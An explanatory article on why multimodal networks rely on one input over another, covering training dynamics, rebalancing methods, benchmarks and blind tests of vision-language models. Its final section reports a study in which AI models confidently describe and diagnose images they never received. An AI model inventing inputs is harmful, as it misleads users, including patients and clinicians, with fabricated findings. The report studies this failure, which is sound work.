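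With 100 effective parameters and only 70 examples, the network could fit the noise. The late-fusion network learned from the faster input first, then overfitted to it during the plateau, when its training loss hardly moved but its error on new data rose. Early stopping, a common safeguard, keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out data, but here that version had not yet learned from the slower input. Training until the network had learned from both inputs left it overfitted to the faster one, which can produce a higher error than training on one input alone. The early-fusion network avoided this dilemma because it learned from both inputs before it overfitted substantially.

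### Why the less useful input can come first

A late-fusion network sometimes first learns the input that lowers the loss less. Zhang and colleagues call this "superficial modality preference". It happens, for example, when the inputs are still uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, but the target is now y = 0.4x_A + x_B.

A's covariance with the target is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and B's is 1 × 1 = 1.0, so the network learns from A first. But A explains only 0.4² × 4 = 0.64 of the target's variance, while B explains 1.0. The network's loss during the unimodal phase is therefore higher than if it had learned from B first.

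The order in which the network learns from the inputs depends on their scale. Recording A in units half the size doubles its covariance with the target, but the share of the target's variance that A explains stays the same. If A had a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.8, it would carry the same information, but its covariance with the target would be 0.8 and the network would learn from B first. Amplifying an input makes it more available without making it more predictive, as in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues. Rescaling the inputs to a common variance removes the problem in this example. Whether it would help with images and text is less clear, because their encoders also determine how strong a signal reaches the fusion layer.

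### Random starting weights

The linear theory assumes that both branches start at about the same size, so the data determine which input the network learns first. In a nonlinear network, small random differences between the starting weights can matter much more. Huang and colleagues proved this for a late-fusion network trained on a simplified classification task.

Each class in the data has a characteristic feature in each of two modalities. A product category, for instance, might have a typical shape in the picture and a typical word in the description. In most examples, both of the correct class's features are strong, but occasionally one is too weak to identify the class. A network should therefore learn both features, so that it can use one when the other is weak.

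The units in their encoders respond very weakly until their input passes a threshold. As a result, a unit that already matches a feature slightly better also improves faster. If g measures how well an encoder's best unit matches a class's feature, then in the simplest case g changes at each step by approximately:

Δg ≈ η · s · g²

Here s reflects the strength of the training signal. In the linear network, a weight grows in proportion to its current size, so with equal rates a 10% lead stays at 10%. Here, a weight grows in proportion to the square of its current size, so the lead widens. For example, if two encoders have equally strong signals and their weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second weight has reached only about 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

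In modality competition, the encoder with the better combination of starting weights and signal strength for a given class learns that class's feature, while the other stays near its starting point. Gradient starvation then keeps it there. A stronger signal improves a modality's chances, but even a much weaker modality has some chance of being learned instead. Because this happens separately for each class, one network can learn some classes from images and others from text. This fits the product experiment, in which the jointly trained image encoder failed completely on some classes but not on others.

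The proof also gives the error rate on new examples. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the shares of examples in which each modality's feature is weak, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities that the network learns from each modality. The jointly trained network's error rate is then approximately:

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

If one modality's features are weak in 2% of examples, the other's are weak in 6%, and joint training is equally likely to learn either modality, the joint network is wrong on 4% of examples on average. A network trained only on the better modality would be wrong on 2%. If the weak features occur independently, both are weak in only 0.12% of examples, so a network that had learned both modalities could do far better.

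The theorem shows that the neglected encoder has an error rate of at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The paper describes this as almost random guessing, but random guessing among K equally common classes has an error rate of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the theorem guarantees an error rate of only 1%, which an encoder would have if it failed on a single class. The proof assumes that features do not overlap and that the number of classes is large, and it covers only encoders with one layer. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) uses the same data model and argues that training each encoder separately first can prevent the competition, which also suggests that the network's starting state matters.

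### Greedy learning and conditional utilization

Wu and colleagues studied a different architecture, with a branch for each modality and fusion modules that pass information between the branches at several layers. Each branch makes its own prediction, and training reduces the sum of the two losses. A branch can lower its loss either by learning from its own input or by using information from the other branch.

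To test their hypothesis that networks rely on the modality they learn from fastest, they introduced the conditional utilization rate. For modality B given modality A, it is:

u(B | A) = (accuracy of branch A with information from B − its accuracy without it) / (its accuracy with it)

Replacing B's features in the fusion modules with their average over the training set removes the information from B but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The rate therefore describes how a trained network uses its inputs.

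In one network that recognized hand gestures from depth and color video, the rate for depth given color was 0.63, meaning that the color branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from depth. If it had been right 80% of the time, for example, it would have dropped to about 30%. The rate for color given depth was 0.01, so the depth branch was almost as accurate without information from color.

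These numbers show a strong imbalance, but they do not rule out that color was simply redundant once the network had depth.

Wu and colleagues' experiments with identical inputs help separate the effects of data and chance. The researchers trained dozens of networks with different starting weights and learning rates. When both inputs were copies of the same data, many networks still relied heavily on one copy, but about as many favored the first as the second. When the inputs were two different modalities, the networks favored the same one on average. The average difference between the two utilization rates was about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for the colored and grey digits described earlier, and 0.1 for front and rear views of three-dimensional objects. Differences between the modalities therefore seem to create a general preference, while chance affects how far an individual network follows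 it.

The researchers also estimated learning speed by comparing the size of the updates in the parts of the network that carry each modality. The differences in speed were distributed similarly to the differences in utilization. This supports the hypothesis, but a correlation cannot show that speed caused the reliance. The digit experiment is better evidence, because accuracy doubled when the researchers intervened to balance the learning speeds.

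Adding a penalty on large weights also made the imbalance worse on the object views, probably because learning from a second input requires additional weights. The penalty discourages these weights even when they would slightly improve the predictions.

Joint training can outperform the best single modality despite an imbalance between modalities. On the object views, the ordinary joint network reached 90.1%, compared with 89.3% for the best single-view network. For gestures, the figures were 79.8% and 77.6%. These results differ from Huang and colleagues' theorem, in which joint training does no better than the best single modality. The theorem covers late fusion, whereas the branches in Wu and colleagues' networks exchange information before making predictions.

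### Information that exists only in combination

In most of these examples each input is useful by itself. Sometimes, however, two inputs predict the output only when a model combines them. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, review methods for separating this kind of information from the rest. Partial information decomposition splits what A and B together tell about Y into four parts:

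I(Y; A, B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

R is redundant information, which either input provides. U_A and U_B are the information unique to A and to B, respectively. S is synergy, which neither input provides alone. The conditional mutual information I(Y; B | A) equals U_B + S.

A simple case of pure synergy is the exclusive-or rule, under which the output is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. For example, one photograph might show a red cup and a blue plate, and another a blue cup and a red plate. The answer to "Is the cup red?" is yes for the first photograph and no for the second. For "Is the plate red?", the only other possible question, the answers are reversed.

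If all four combinations of question and photograph are equally common, the answer is "yes" half the time for each question and for each photograph. Neither input alone reduces uncertainty about the answer, but together they determine it, so all of the information (1 bit) is synergy.

Some late-fusion networks cannot represent this rule, however long they train. Suppose a network adds a score for the question to a score for the photograph and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The two combinations with the answer "yes" contain each question and each photograph once, and so do the two with the answer "no". The combined total must therefore be the same for both pairs, but the rule requires it to be positive for the "yes" pair and not positive for the "no" pair. More powerful encoders would not help, because the network would still add the two scores.

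A network that mixes the question and photograph in its hidden layers can represent the rule, but neither input covaries with the answer, so neither can start the learning on its own. If cup questions in the training data had the answer "yes" more often than plate questions, the network could improve by learning that regularity first. Updating the image encoder faster would not by itself create a signal that depends on the combination of inputs, so learning synergy may need training methods that target it directly.

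An input that is useless alone does not always cause this difficulty. In the earlier example, y = x_A + x_B with standard deviations of 2 and 1, a correlation of −0.5 makes the covariance between x_B and y zero. If the inputs are also normally distributed, x_B alone gives no information about y. But once the network has fitted A, x_B predicts the remaining error, and the formula gives a time ratio of 5. In the exclusive-or case, the network cannot fit A first because there is nothing to learn from A alone.

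Synergy also complicates the use of conditional utilization rates. A network that learned the exclusive-or rule would fall from 100% to 50% accuracy when either input was missing, so both rates would be 0.5. A network that learned nothing would have 50% accuracy with or without either input, so both rates would be zero. The difference between the rates is zero in both networks, even though only the first uses its inputs.

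### From linear networks to transformers

Several of the linear results carry over to small nonlinear networks. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on targets that were weighted sums of the inputs. Learning took about twice as long as in linear networks, but the time ratios closely followed the formula.

They also tested deeper networks on a digit task with two input images. Noise corrupted one image in 60% of examples and the other in 20%, while both were clean in the remaining 20%. The networks learned faster from the image that was noisy less often. In a five-layer fully connected network, the time ratio was 1.3 with fusion at the first layer and 6.4 with fusion at the last. In convolutional networks, the ratio rose less, from 1.0 to 2.5.

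In the theory for deeper linear networks, learning from the faster modality also strengthens the layers after the fusion point, which then pass a larger gradient back to the slower modality's branch. Networks that fuse earlier have more of these shared layers.

But early fusion is not always better. In another test, the target was x_A plus the exclusive-or of two numbers that both belonged to x_B. Late-fusion networks always learned this task, but early-fusion networks sometimes failed when x_A varied widely, because their hidden units aligned with x_A and did not form the features needed for the exclusive-or. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early fusion helps with information that spans modalities, while late fusion helps networks extract complicated features from one modality. Because the exclusive-or used only x_B, the test does not show how either design handles synergy between two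 inputs.

There is some theoretical reason to expect similar plateaus in larger models. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains how fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks can move from one saddle to another as they learn solutions that need more units or attention heads. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* suggests that deep networks with rectified linear units behave similarly when they start from small weights. But simplicity in the first paper refers to how many units a solution needs, not how many modalities it uses.

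*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They trained small, two-layer transformers to classify a new item from labeled examples in the input, with each item represented in two synthetic modalities. After pretraining on one modality with 8,192 classes, the models needed only 256 classes in the other to do the task well. When they trained models on both modalities from scratch, performance depended more on the variety of data in the second modality than in the first. They attribute this to that modality's position in the sequence, directly before the label.

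The experiment shows that training order and position can change the roles of two modalities in a transformer. It does not show a unimodal phase, because it measured how much data the models needed to learn from examples in the input. The researchers also found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a pretrained vision-language model with about three billion parameters, largely reuses attention heads from its language model to copy labels from examples. This is evidence about how the model uses examples, but not about whether learning from text slowed its learning from images.

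The linear theory is hard to apply to such models because it assumes that all the weights start small and random. A typical vision-language model starts with a language model already trained on text, so it resembles a network in the middle of its unimodal phase. But its image encoder is often pretrained too, so the image branch does not start near zero, and the weights in the many layers after the fusion point are already large enough to pass gradients back to it. These conditions could shorten or remove the delay. None of these studies tracked when a large pretrained transformer learns from each modality during joint training, so the size of the effect in such models is unknown.

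## Training methods that rebalance the inputs

Balanced data removes a shortcut from the training set, but for many tasks nobody can collect enough examples in which relying on the easy input gives the wrong answer. An alternative is to keep the data and change how the network learns from it. Most such methods estimate how much the network has learned from each modality, then help it learn from the one that is behind.

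Many of these methods are tested on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which 91 actors express one of six emotions. The network receives the sound and the video and has to name the emotion. In *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a late-fusion network on both inputs together, and it was right 61.1% of the time. Networks trained on only one input did better, with 62.6% for sound and 75.9% for video.

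### Reweighting losses and gradients

Gradient-Blending, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives each modality its own loss alongside the joint one and weights these losses by how much each part overfits. It measures this with an overfitting-to-generalization ratio, which divides the growth of the gap between training loss and held-out loss by the improvement in held-out loss (Xu, Cui and colleagues, *BalanceBenchmark*, 2025). If the training loss for sound falls by 0.6 and its held-out loss by 0.2, the gap has grown by 0.4 and the ratio is 2. If the figures for video are 0.4 and 0.3, its ratio is a third, so video gets more weight. The method requires an extra classifier for each modality and some data held back for the measurement.

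On-the-fly gradient modulation, from Peng and colleagues (2022), slows the modality that is ahead. At each step it compares the size of the modalities' outputs and shrinks the gradient of the larger one. If that is modality A, its encoder's weights θ_A change by:

θ_A ← θ_A − η · κ_A · ∂L/∂θ_A, with κ_A < 1

The method assumes that a good multimodal network's outputs for the different modalities should be similar in size. It also needs a separate output for each modality, so it only works with late fusion.

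Li and colleagues designed adaptive gradient modulation to avoid both restrictions. They run the network three times on each batch of examples: with both inputs, with A replaced by zeros, and with B replaced by zeros. A's share of the output f is then:

f_A = ½ [f(A, B) − f(0, B) + f(A, 0)]

The shares f_A and f_B add up to the full output, whatever the fusion design. Next, they calculate s_A, the average log probability that A's share alone gives to the correct answer, and use it to set the coefficient:

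r_A = exp(s_A − s_B)

κ_A = exp(−α(r_A − τ_A))

α sets the strength of the correction, and τ_A is r_A calculated from running averages. One equation in the paper gives s the opposite sign, which would speed up the stronger modality, but the paper's algorithm and explanation agree with the version here. With α = 1, if A is ahead by 1.0 on the current batch and by 0.5 on average, the coefficient is about 0.34 for A and 1.27 for B. The method therefore corrects a lead that is larger than usual but not a stable one. Li and colleagues report that this worked better than requiring equal contributions. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of modalities, and three modalities require seven runs.

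On CREMA-D, adaptive modulation raised late-fusion accuracy from 61.1% to 78.5%, compared with 68.2% for on-the-fly modulation and 62.0% for Gradient-Blending. Most of that gain only brought the model up to the 75.9% that the video network achieved alone. With early fusion, adaptive modulation reached 81.5%, nearly six points above video alone. Gains were much smaller where joint training already worked reasonably well. Accuracy rose 2.4 points on a task with spoken and written digits, and about one point on two published networks with elaborate fusion designs.

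### Penalizing large output scores

The penalty proposed in *Gradient Starvation* needs no estimate of how each modality is doing. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on the output score f, or logit:

L = log(1 + e^(−z)) + (λ/2) · f²

Without the penalty, a larger margin z always lowers the loss. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, and training pushes examples with larger margins back toward that value. An easy feature that is stronger in some examples than in others cannot bring them all to the same margin, so the model can still lower the loss by using a harder feature. In the wide networks covered by the theory, the penalty removes the interaction between features that causes starvation. In the experiment with two crescents, it restored the curved boundary.

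The formula also suggests that the penalty can fail when a shortcut is equally strong in every example, like a red arrow of fixed size. Such a shortcut can bring every score to the target by itself, leaving no signal for learning anything else. The penalty adds almost no computation, but it was designed for features in general, not for networks with a separate encoder per modality.

### Training the encoders before joining them

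If one encoder dominates because it learns faster, training the other alone first could compensate, but it is difficult to decide for how long. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* analyzes this problem for the simplified data that Huang and colleagues used. With this data, starting weights and signal strength together determine which encoder learns a class. If separate training brings the two encoders close enough in this combined strength, the network learns from both modalities, and its error rate is at most on the order of 1/K² for K classes, rather than at least on the order of 1/K. The weaker encoder stays behind if it is trained too briefly and becomes dominant if it is trained too long.

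An experiment on CREMA-D shows that accuracy depends strongly on how long each encoder is trained. The researchers trained the sound and video encoders separately for various numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), then joined them in 25 combinations. With five epochs of sound training, final accuracy was 60.1% after one epoch of video training and 83.1% after 150. Training the sound encoder longer reduced accuracy. With 200 epochs of video training, accuracy fell from 83.0% after 5 epochs of sound training to 76.9% after 25.

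A controller based on partial information decomposition avoids the need to search through such combinations. Every few epochs, it freezes both encoders, groups each one's features into a few clusters and counts how often each pair of clusters occurs with each emotion. It uses these counts to estimate the redundant, unique and synergistic information. If one modality has far more unique information than the other, the controller pauses that modality's encoder and trains the other. It also tracks synergy, which tends to rise and then fall during separate training, and starts joint training once synergy has dropped noticeably below its peak. On CREMA-D, a conventional solver took over 14 minutes for each estimate, while the controller's solver took between one and ten seconds.

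The method scored highest on all four datasets in the paper:

| Dataset | Best competing method | Two-stage schedule |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions from sound and video) | 79.8% | 83.5% |
| AVE (events from sound and video) | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Colored and grey digits | 81.9% | 95.8% |
| UCF-101 (actions from images and motion) | 85.3% | 93.8% |

Several details weaken this comparison. On the digits, a network given only the more reliable input reached 99.3%, higher than the best joint network, so adding the second input still reduced accuracy. On UCF-101, all but one of the competitors' scores are identical to those Xu and colleagues had published, which suggests that nobody reran the competing methods. The exception, 68.8% for Gradient-Blending, is the score Xu and colleagues give for a different dataset; for UCF-101 they give 85.0%. Xu and colleagues also trained for 70 epochs, whereas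 the two-stage schedule allows up to 150 epochs of separate training and another 100 of joint training. Longer training may therefore explain part of the large margin on UCF-101.

It is also unclear how much the balancing rule contributes. On CREMA-D, turning it off worked as well as the best setting, and a very strict rule did slightly worse. The fixed schedule of 5 and 150 epochs came within half a point of the controller. A long head start for video and a well-timed switch to joint training seem to matter most. Timing the switch appears to require some measure of how the inputs combine, since a controller that used ordinary mutual information for both decisions reached only 72.3%.

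The estimates are rough. After one epoch, the fast solver estimated that sound carried 2.54 bits of unique information, nearly enough to identify one of six emotions every time. No sound-only network in the paper comes close to that accuracy. At another point, the fast solver estimated synergy at 0.56 bits, while the conventional solver estimated 0.30. The two solvers agree on the direction of change, which is sufficient for the controller.

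### Masking an input

Another family of methods hides the dominant modality some of the time so that the network can't always rely on it. Adaptive Mask Co-optimization masks some of that modality's features according to how well the modality is performing, and On-the-fly Prediction Modulation drops them with a probability that changes during training. Both add very little computation. But this kind of masking only trains a network to predict from whatever remains. When the answer depends on a combination of inputs, as in the exclusive-or rule, the network learns nothing from a masked example because the remaining input doesn't predict the answer.

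Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, use masking for the opposite purpose. They train the network to be right when it has both inputs and unsure when part of one is missing:

loss = −log q(Y | A, B) + λ · KL( q(· | Ã, B) ‖ r )

Here q is the network's predicted distribution, Ã is a corrupted version of A, and r is a fixed reference distribution that does not depend on the input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows as the prediction for the corrupted pair becomes more confident than r. A network that stays confident when A is corrupted must be relying on something other than the combination of A and B, and the penalty discourages this. A matching term applies the same penalty when B is corrupted.

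SynIB can choose which features to corrupt in two ways. The simpler version replaces randomly chosen features with noise. In the learned version, a second network finds the smallest set of features whose removal stops modality A from predicting the answer on its own. SynIB then keeps those features and corrupts the rest, leaving only the cues that a single-modality shortcut would use.

Kontras and colleagues first tested SynIB on synthetic data in which 10% of the examples followed an exclusive-or rule and the rest needed only one input. An ordinary network scored 94.4% overall but 50%, or chance, on the exclusive-or examples. SynIB scored 89% on those examples with learned masks and 87% with random ones.

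They attribute the ordinary network's failure to memorization rather than starvation. The exclusive-or examples produced the strongest training signal of any group, and their gradients did not conflict with those of the other groups. The network's loss on these examples fell to zero in training but rose on held-out data, so it had memorized the training examples without learning the rule. When few examples need both inputs, giving the weaker modality more gradient may only speed up memorization. This result may explain why balancing alone might fail to produce synergy, but it comes from one small synthetic task.

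On real data, the researchers looked at test examples that every single-modality model got wrong. The table shows how many percentage points better SynIB with learned masks did than the best competitor. Four of the competitors were balancing methods.

| Task | Share of test set that single-modality models all got wrong | Gain on that share | Gain on full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 26.5% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
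| Sarcasm (MUStARD) | 12.7% | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Humor (UR-Funny) | 11.6% | 3.6 | −0.9 |

The corresponding group in a fourth task, sentiment, had only 17 examples, too few for firm conclusions. Random masks did as well as learned ones on the memes but were less consistent elsewhere.

The gains on hard examples should be interpreted with some caution. Single-modality models score zero on this group by definition, so any model that makes different mistakes will score higher, and guessing in a two-way choice would get half of them right. The group may also include mislabeled examples. Accuracy on the full test sets is a useful check, because a model that had only become more erratic would lose accuracy on other examples. SynIB mostly did not.

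A cleaner test used clips from CREMA-D in which the researchers had replaced the sound with a recording of a contradictory emotion and labeled the result "ironic". Neither input alone reveals the irony. At an irony rate of 0.5, SynIB raised the class's F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 17.6 to 21.7 out of 100. SynIB did better than its competitors at every rate tested but still detected irony poorly.

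SynIB needs about three passes through the network per training step for two modalities, and the learned version also has to train the mask. Training a network to be unsure without one of its inputs could also make it less confident than it should be when that input really is missing, for example when a camera fails but the sound alone is sufficient.

*MSCR* (2026) uses almost the reverse of SynIB's penalty. It swaps one modality between examples and penalizes the fusion network when its predictions change a lot, treating a large change as a sign of excessive reliance on that modality. SynIB instead favors predictions that lose confidence when an input is damaged. Sensitivity to an input can be a sign that the input dominates or that the model is properly combining it with others, and *MSCR* acknowledges that lowering sensitivity does not guarantee synergy.

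Another option is to change what the encoders learn before any classification. *The More, the Merrier* (Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues, 2025) trains encoders for three modalities to match the combined features of two with the features of the third. On a synthetic exclusive-or task, this method learned the relationship between the modalities, while matching them only in pairs did no better than chance.

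### Comparisons under shared settings

Xu and colleagues tested 17 methods on seven datasets, using the same network, optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs for every method on a given dataset. This is fairer than comparing published scores, but each method also has its own settings, and the paper does not report tuning these equally across methods. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the methods on four of the datasets.

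| Training method | CREMA-D | UCF-101 | CMU-MOSEI | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single modality | 59.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary joint training | 65.5 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Gradient-Blending | 71.6 | 85.0 | 79.6 | 51.4 |
| On-the-fly gradient modulation | 67.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 48.3 |
| Adaptive gradient modulation | 71.6 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 49.1 |
| Adaptive Mask Co-optimization | 73.3 | 86.9 | 79.5 | 49.1 |
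| MMPareto | 80.0 | 85.3 | 81.2 | 49.4 |

MMPareto, which did best on three of the seven datasets, adds a loss for each modality and combines their gradients into a direction that reduces all the losses. Almost every method improved on ordinary joint training, but often by only a point or two. On CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment task with text, sound and video, a network that received only text beat 13 of the 16 methods with reported results.

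In this benchmark, the two masking methods beat ordinary joint training on all seven datasets, by 0.5 to 7.8 points. On CMU-MOSEI, however, both still scored lower than a model using text alone.

Gains shrink outside the papers that introduced the methods. Adaptive gradient modulation added 17.3 points on CREMA-D in its own paper but 6.1 in the benchmark. This is probably partly because video alone scored 75.9% in the paper's set-up and 58.1% in the benchmark's, which left less to recover. *AIM* (2025), which introduced a later method, reports a gain of 13.9 points on the same dataset. Its comparison also implies a gain of about 12 points for an older method, MLA, which gained 6.8 in the benchmark. Gains on CREMA-D are hard to interpret without knowing how well each input does alone.

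Methods that adjust gradients or alternate between modalities needed about twice as much computation on average as those that change the loss, and nearly two and a half times as much as those that change the features or the fusion.

### Is balance the right aim?

Xu and colleagues also varied the settings of two methods on CREMA-D to see how accuracy depends on balance. Accuracy rose and then leveled off as the modalities became more balanced. It dropped at the most balanced setting, where it could fall below the accuracy of ordinary joint training.

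Their measure of balance helps explain this. It uses Shapley values, which average how much accuracy each modality adds over every order in which the modalities could arrive. For two modalities, the imbalance simplifies to:

imbalance = | accuracy with only A − accuracy with only B |

A network can reduce this quantity to zero by getting worse at using A. Like the difference between conditional utilization rates, it does not distinguish a network that has learned an exclusive-or rule from one that has learned nothing.

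Some inputs should also get little weight. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via Mutual Information* (2025) combined three kinds of molecular data in a classification task, one of which (changes in the number of copies of genes) was much less predictive than the others. Adding it helped very little, and in some combinations it lowered accuracy. The classifier was a random forest, which does not learn by gradient descent, so competition between encoders cannot be the cause. The extra input added noise, and forcing a network to use it more would probably lower accuracy further. On CREMA-D, *PDMP* (2026) found further gains from making the network rely more on video than on sound, rather than equally on both.

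The degree of suppression also doesn't show which input a training method should help. To measure suppression, Li and colleagues trained a network on one modality alone, then tested how well a linear function of the joint network's features could reproduce the single-modality network's outputs. The share that the function cannot reproduce is the competition strength. Video was the more informative input on CREMA-D, but its competition strength was 0.76, against 0.46 for sound. On the humor task, video was the least informative of three inputs and had the lowest competition strength, 0.11. Li and colleagues conclude that their results do not support any correlation between a modality's information and its competition strength. They used only a handful of datasets, so they could have missed a weak correlation. Even so, a method that always helps the most suppressed modality would sometimes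 help the wrong one.

Many methods are guided by losses and gradients, which have a similar weakness. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) points out that these signals measure how fast a modality fits the training data. A low loss can mean that the modality is informative, in which case slowing its training is harmful. It can also mean that the network has memorized examples or found a shortcut, in which case slowing it is sensible.

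A defender of these methods can reply that the real target is available information that the model isn't using, and that equal use of the inputs was only a proxy for it. In the earlier split of the loss, the average loss with both inputs is H(Y | A, B) + D, and training can lower only D. A neglected modality should therefore get more training to the extent that learning from it would reduce D. This answers the objection about noisy inputs, because learning from an uninformative input would not reduce D. It also allows the inputs to contribute very unequally.

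The reply is convincing as a goal, but D is hard to measure because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so recent methods use substitutes. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) trains each modality alone and sets its intended contribution according to how confident its predictions are. This lets a strong modality contribute more, but confidence can come from overfitting, and an input that matters only in combination with others gets the lowest possible intended contribution. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (2025) combines what a modality currently adds with an estimate of how much it could improve, because the first measure alone may suppress a weak modality that could still become useful.

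A simple check that needs no such estimate is to compare the joint network with networks that each use one input. If a single-input network does better, as the video network did on CREMA-D, the joint network has certainly left information unused. Even a joint network that does better than every single-input network may still be missing information that is available only from the inputs in combination.

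### Beyond small classifiers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small classifiers. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods remained limited to traditional networks and relatively small datasets. Their own benchmark relies mainly on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and its largest datasets have about 200,000 examples. The tests of adaptive gradient modulation and the two-stage schedule used networks of similar size. SynIB's largest test, on hateful memes, used pretrained encoders with 86 million parameters for images and 184 million for text, far fewer than most current vision-language models have.

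Another obstacle, besides size, is that some methods compare separate outputs for each modality, which a single language model processing image and text together doesn't produce. Adaptive modulation and SynIB only need to blank out or corrupt an input, so they could in principle work there, though they would need several passes per training step. But a vision-language model produces an answer word by word, and many of those words can be predicted from the preceding text whatever the image shows. A penalty on confidence without the image would have to apply only to words that depend on the image.

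## Testing reliance by removing an input

The simplest way to find out whether a model relies on images is a blind test, in which researchers ask it the same questions with and without their images and compare the scores. They don't need to retrain the model or look inside it, so the test also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. Interpreting the result is harder, because the score without images also depends on the questions, on luck and on how the model reacts to a missing image.

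### Correcting for chance

The obvious summary is the share of accuracy that survives:

raw retention = a_blind / a_full

Here a_full is the accuracy with images and a_blind the accuracy without them. This ratio gives credit for lucky guesses. If every question has four options, a model that scores 50% with images and guesses at random without them still retains half its accuracy. Subtracting the chance level c from both scores removes this credit:

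corrected retention = (a_blind − c) / (a_full − c)

A value of 0 means the model, without the image, does no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means the image adds nothing to its score. For multiple-choice questions, c is the average of 1/k across questions, where k is the number of options in each question. For questions with free-form answers, researchers usually set c to zero.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated both ratios for Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. The table gives their results for the multiple-choice questions in six benchmarks.

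| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

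BLINK, a test of visual perception, and MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, have almost the same raw ratio. But BLINK's questions have fewer options, so guessing accounts for most of its blind score. Without images, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and about two thirds on MathVerse. The BLINK estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.45), but its interval doesn't overlap with the one for MathVerse (0.57 to 0.74).

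Correcting for chance requires choosing a chance level, and the choice can change the result substantially. On HallusionBench, which asks yes/no questions, the model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. Corrected retention is 0.79 if chance is set to zero, as for free-form answers, and −0.26 if it is set to 50%. The ratio also becomes unstable when a model barely beats chance with the image. On one set of multiple-choice questions, InternVL3-9B beat chance by 2.6 percentage points with the image, and its corrected retention was −2.4, with an interval from about −18 to 6.5.

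The formula also assumes that a model without the image will guess. On the same questions, Gemma-3 scored 13.5% with images and 8.6% without, while random guessing would have scored 26.8%. The model probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could recognize, and correcting for lucky guesses cannot fix that.

Retention depends on the questions as well as the model. On free-form questions from ViRL39K, a dataset used to train vision-language models, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy without images and InternVL3-9B kept 48%. Both scored zero without images on a task that asks for the coordinates of a named point in a plot. Ye and colleagues built that task from matched images with different answers, so that no model could pass it from the question alone.

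### Descriptions of absent images

A blind test also shows whether a model notices that the image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that the model never receives. The questions cover 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting, satellite views and birds. For example, one question is what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. A model that relies on images should reply that it has not received one.

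Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants, confidently answered questions about missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting anatomical detail.

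Asadi and colleagues call such an answer, in which the model makes up the input itself, a "mirage." They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input that exists. If an upload failed in a hospital, the model could produce a diagnosis instead of an error message.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a medical image without attaching one, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and included urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. The researchers had told the model that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have encouraged it to report a disease.

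The rates depend on how the researchers counted. GPT-5 judged each response, and any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. A confident general answer would therefore count even if it described nothing visual. The rates also depend on how people access the model. Asadi and colleagues tested the models through the programming interfaces that developers use, and found that the same companies' chat products acknowledged missing images more often. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that difference.

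### Benchmark scores without images

A model that invents an image can still answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with all images and video frames removed. Three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three covered medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top.

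These ratios are not corrected for lucky guesses. Guessing raises the ratio most on VQA-RAD, where all 430 test questions are yes/no and random answers would score 50%. A model that got 75% right with images would keep two thirds of that accuracy without them by answering at random.

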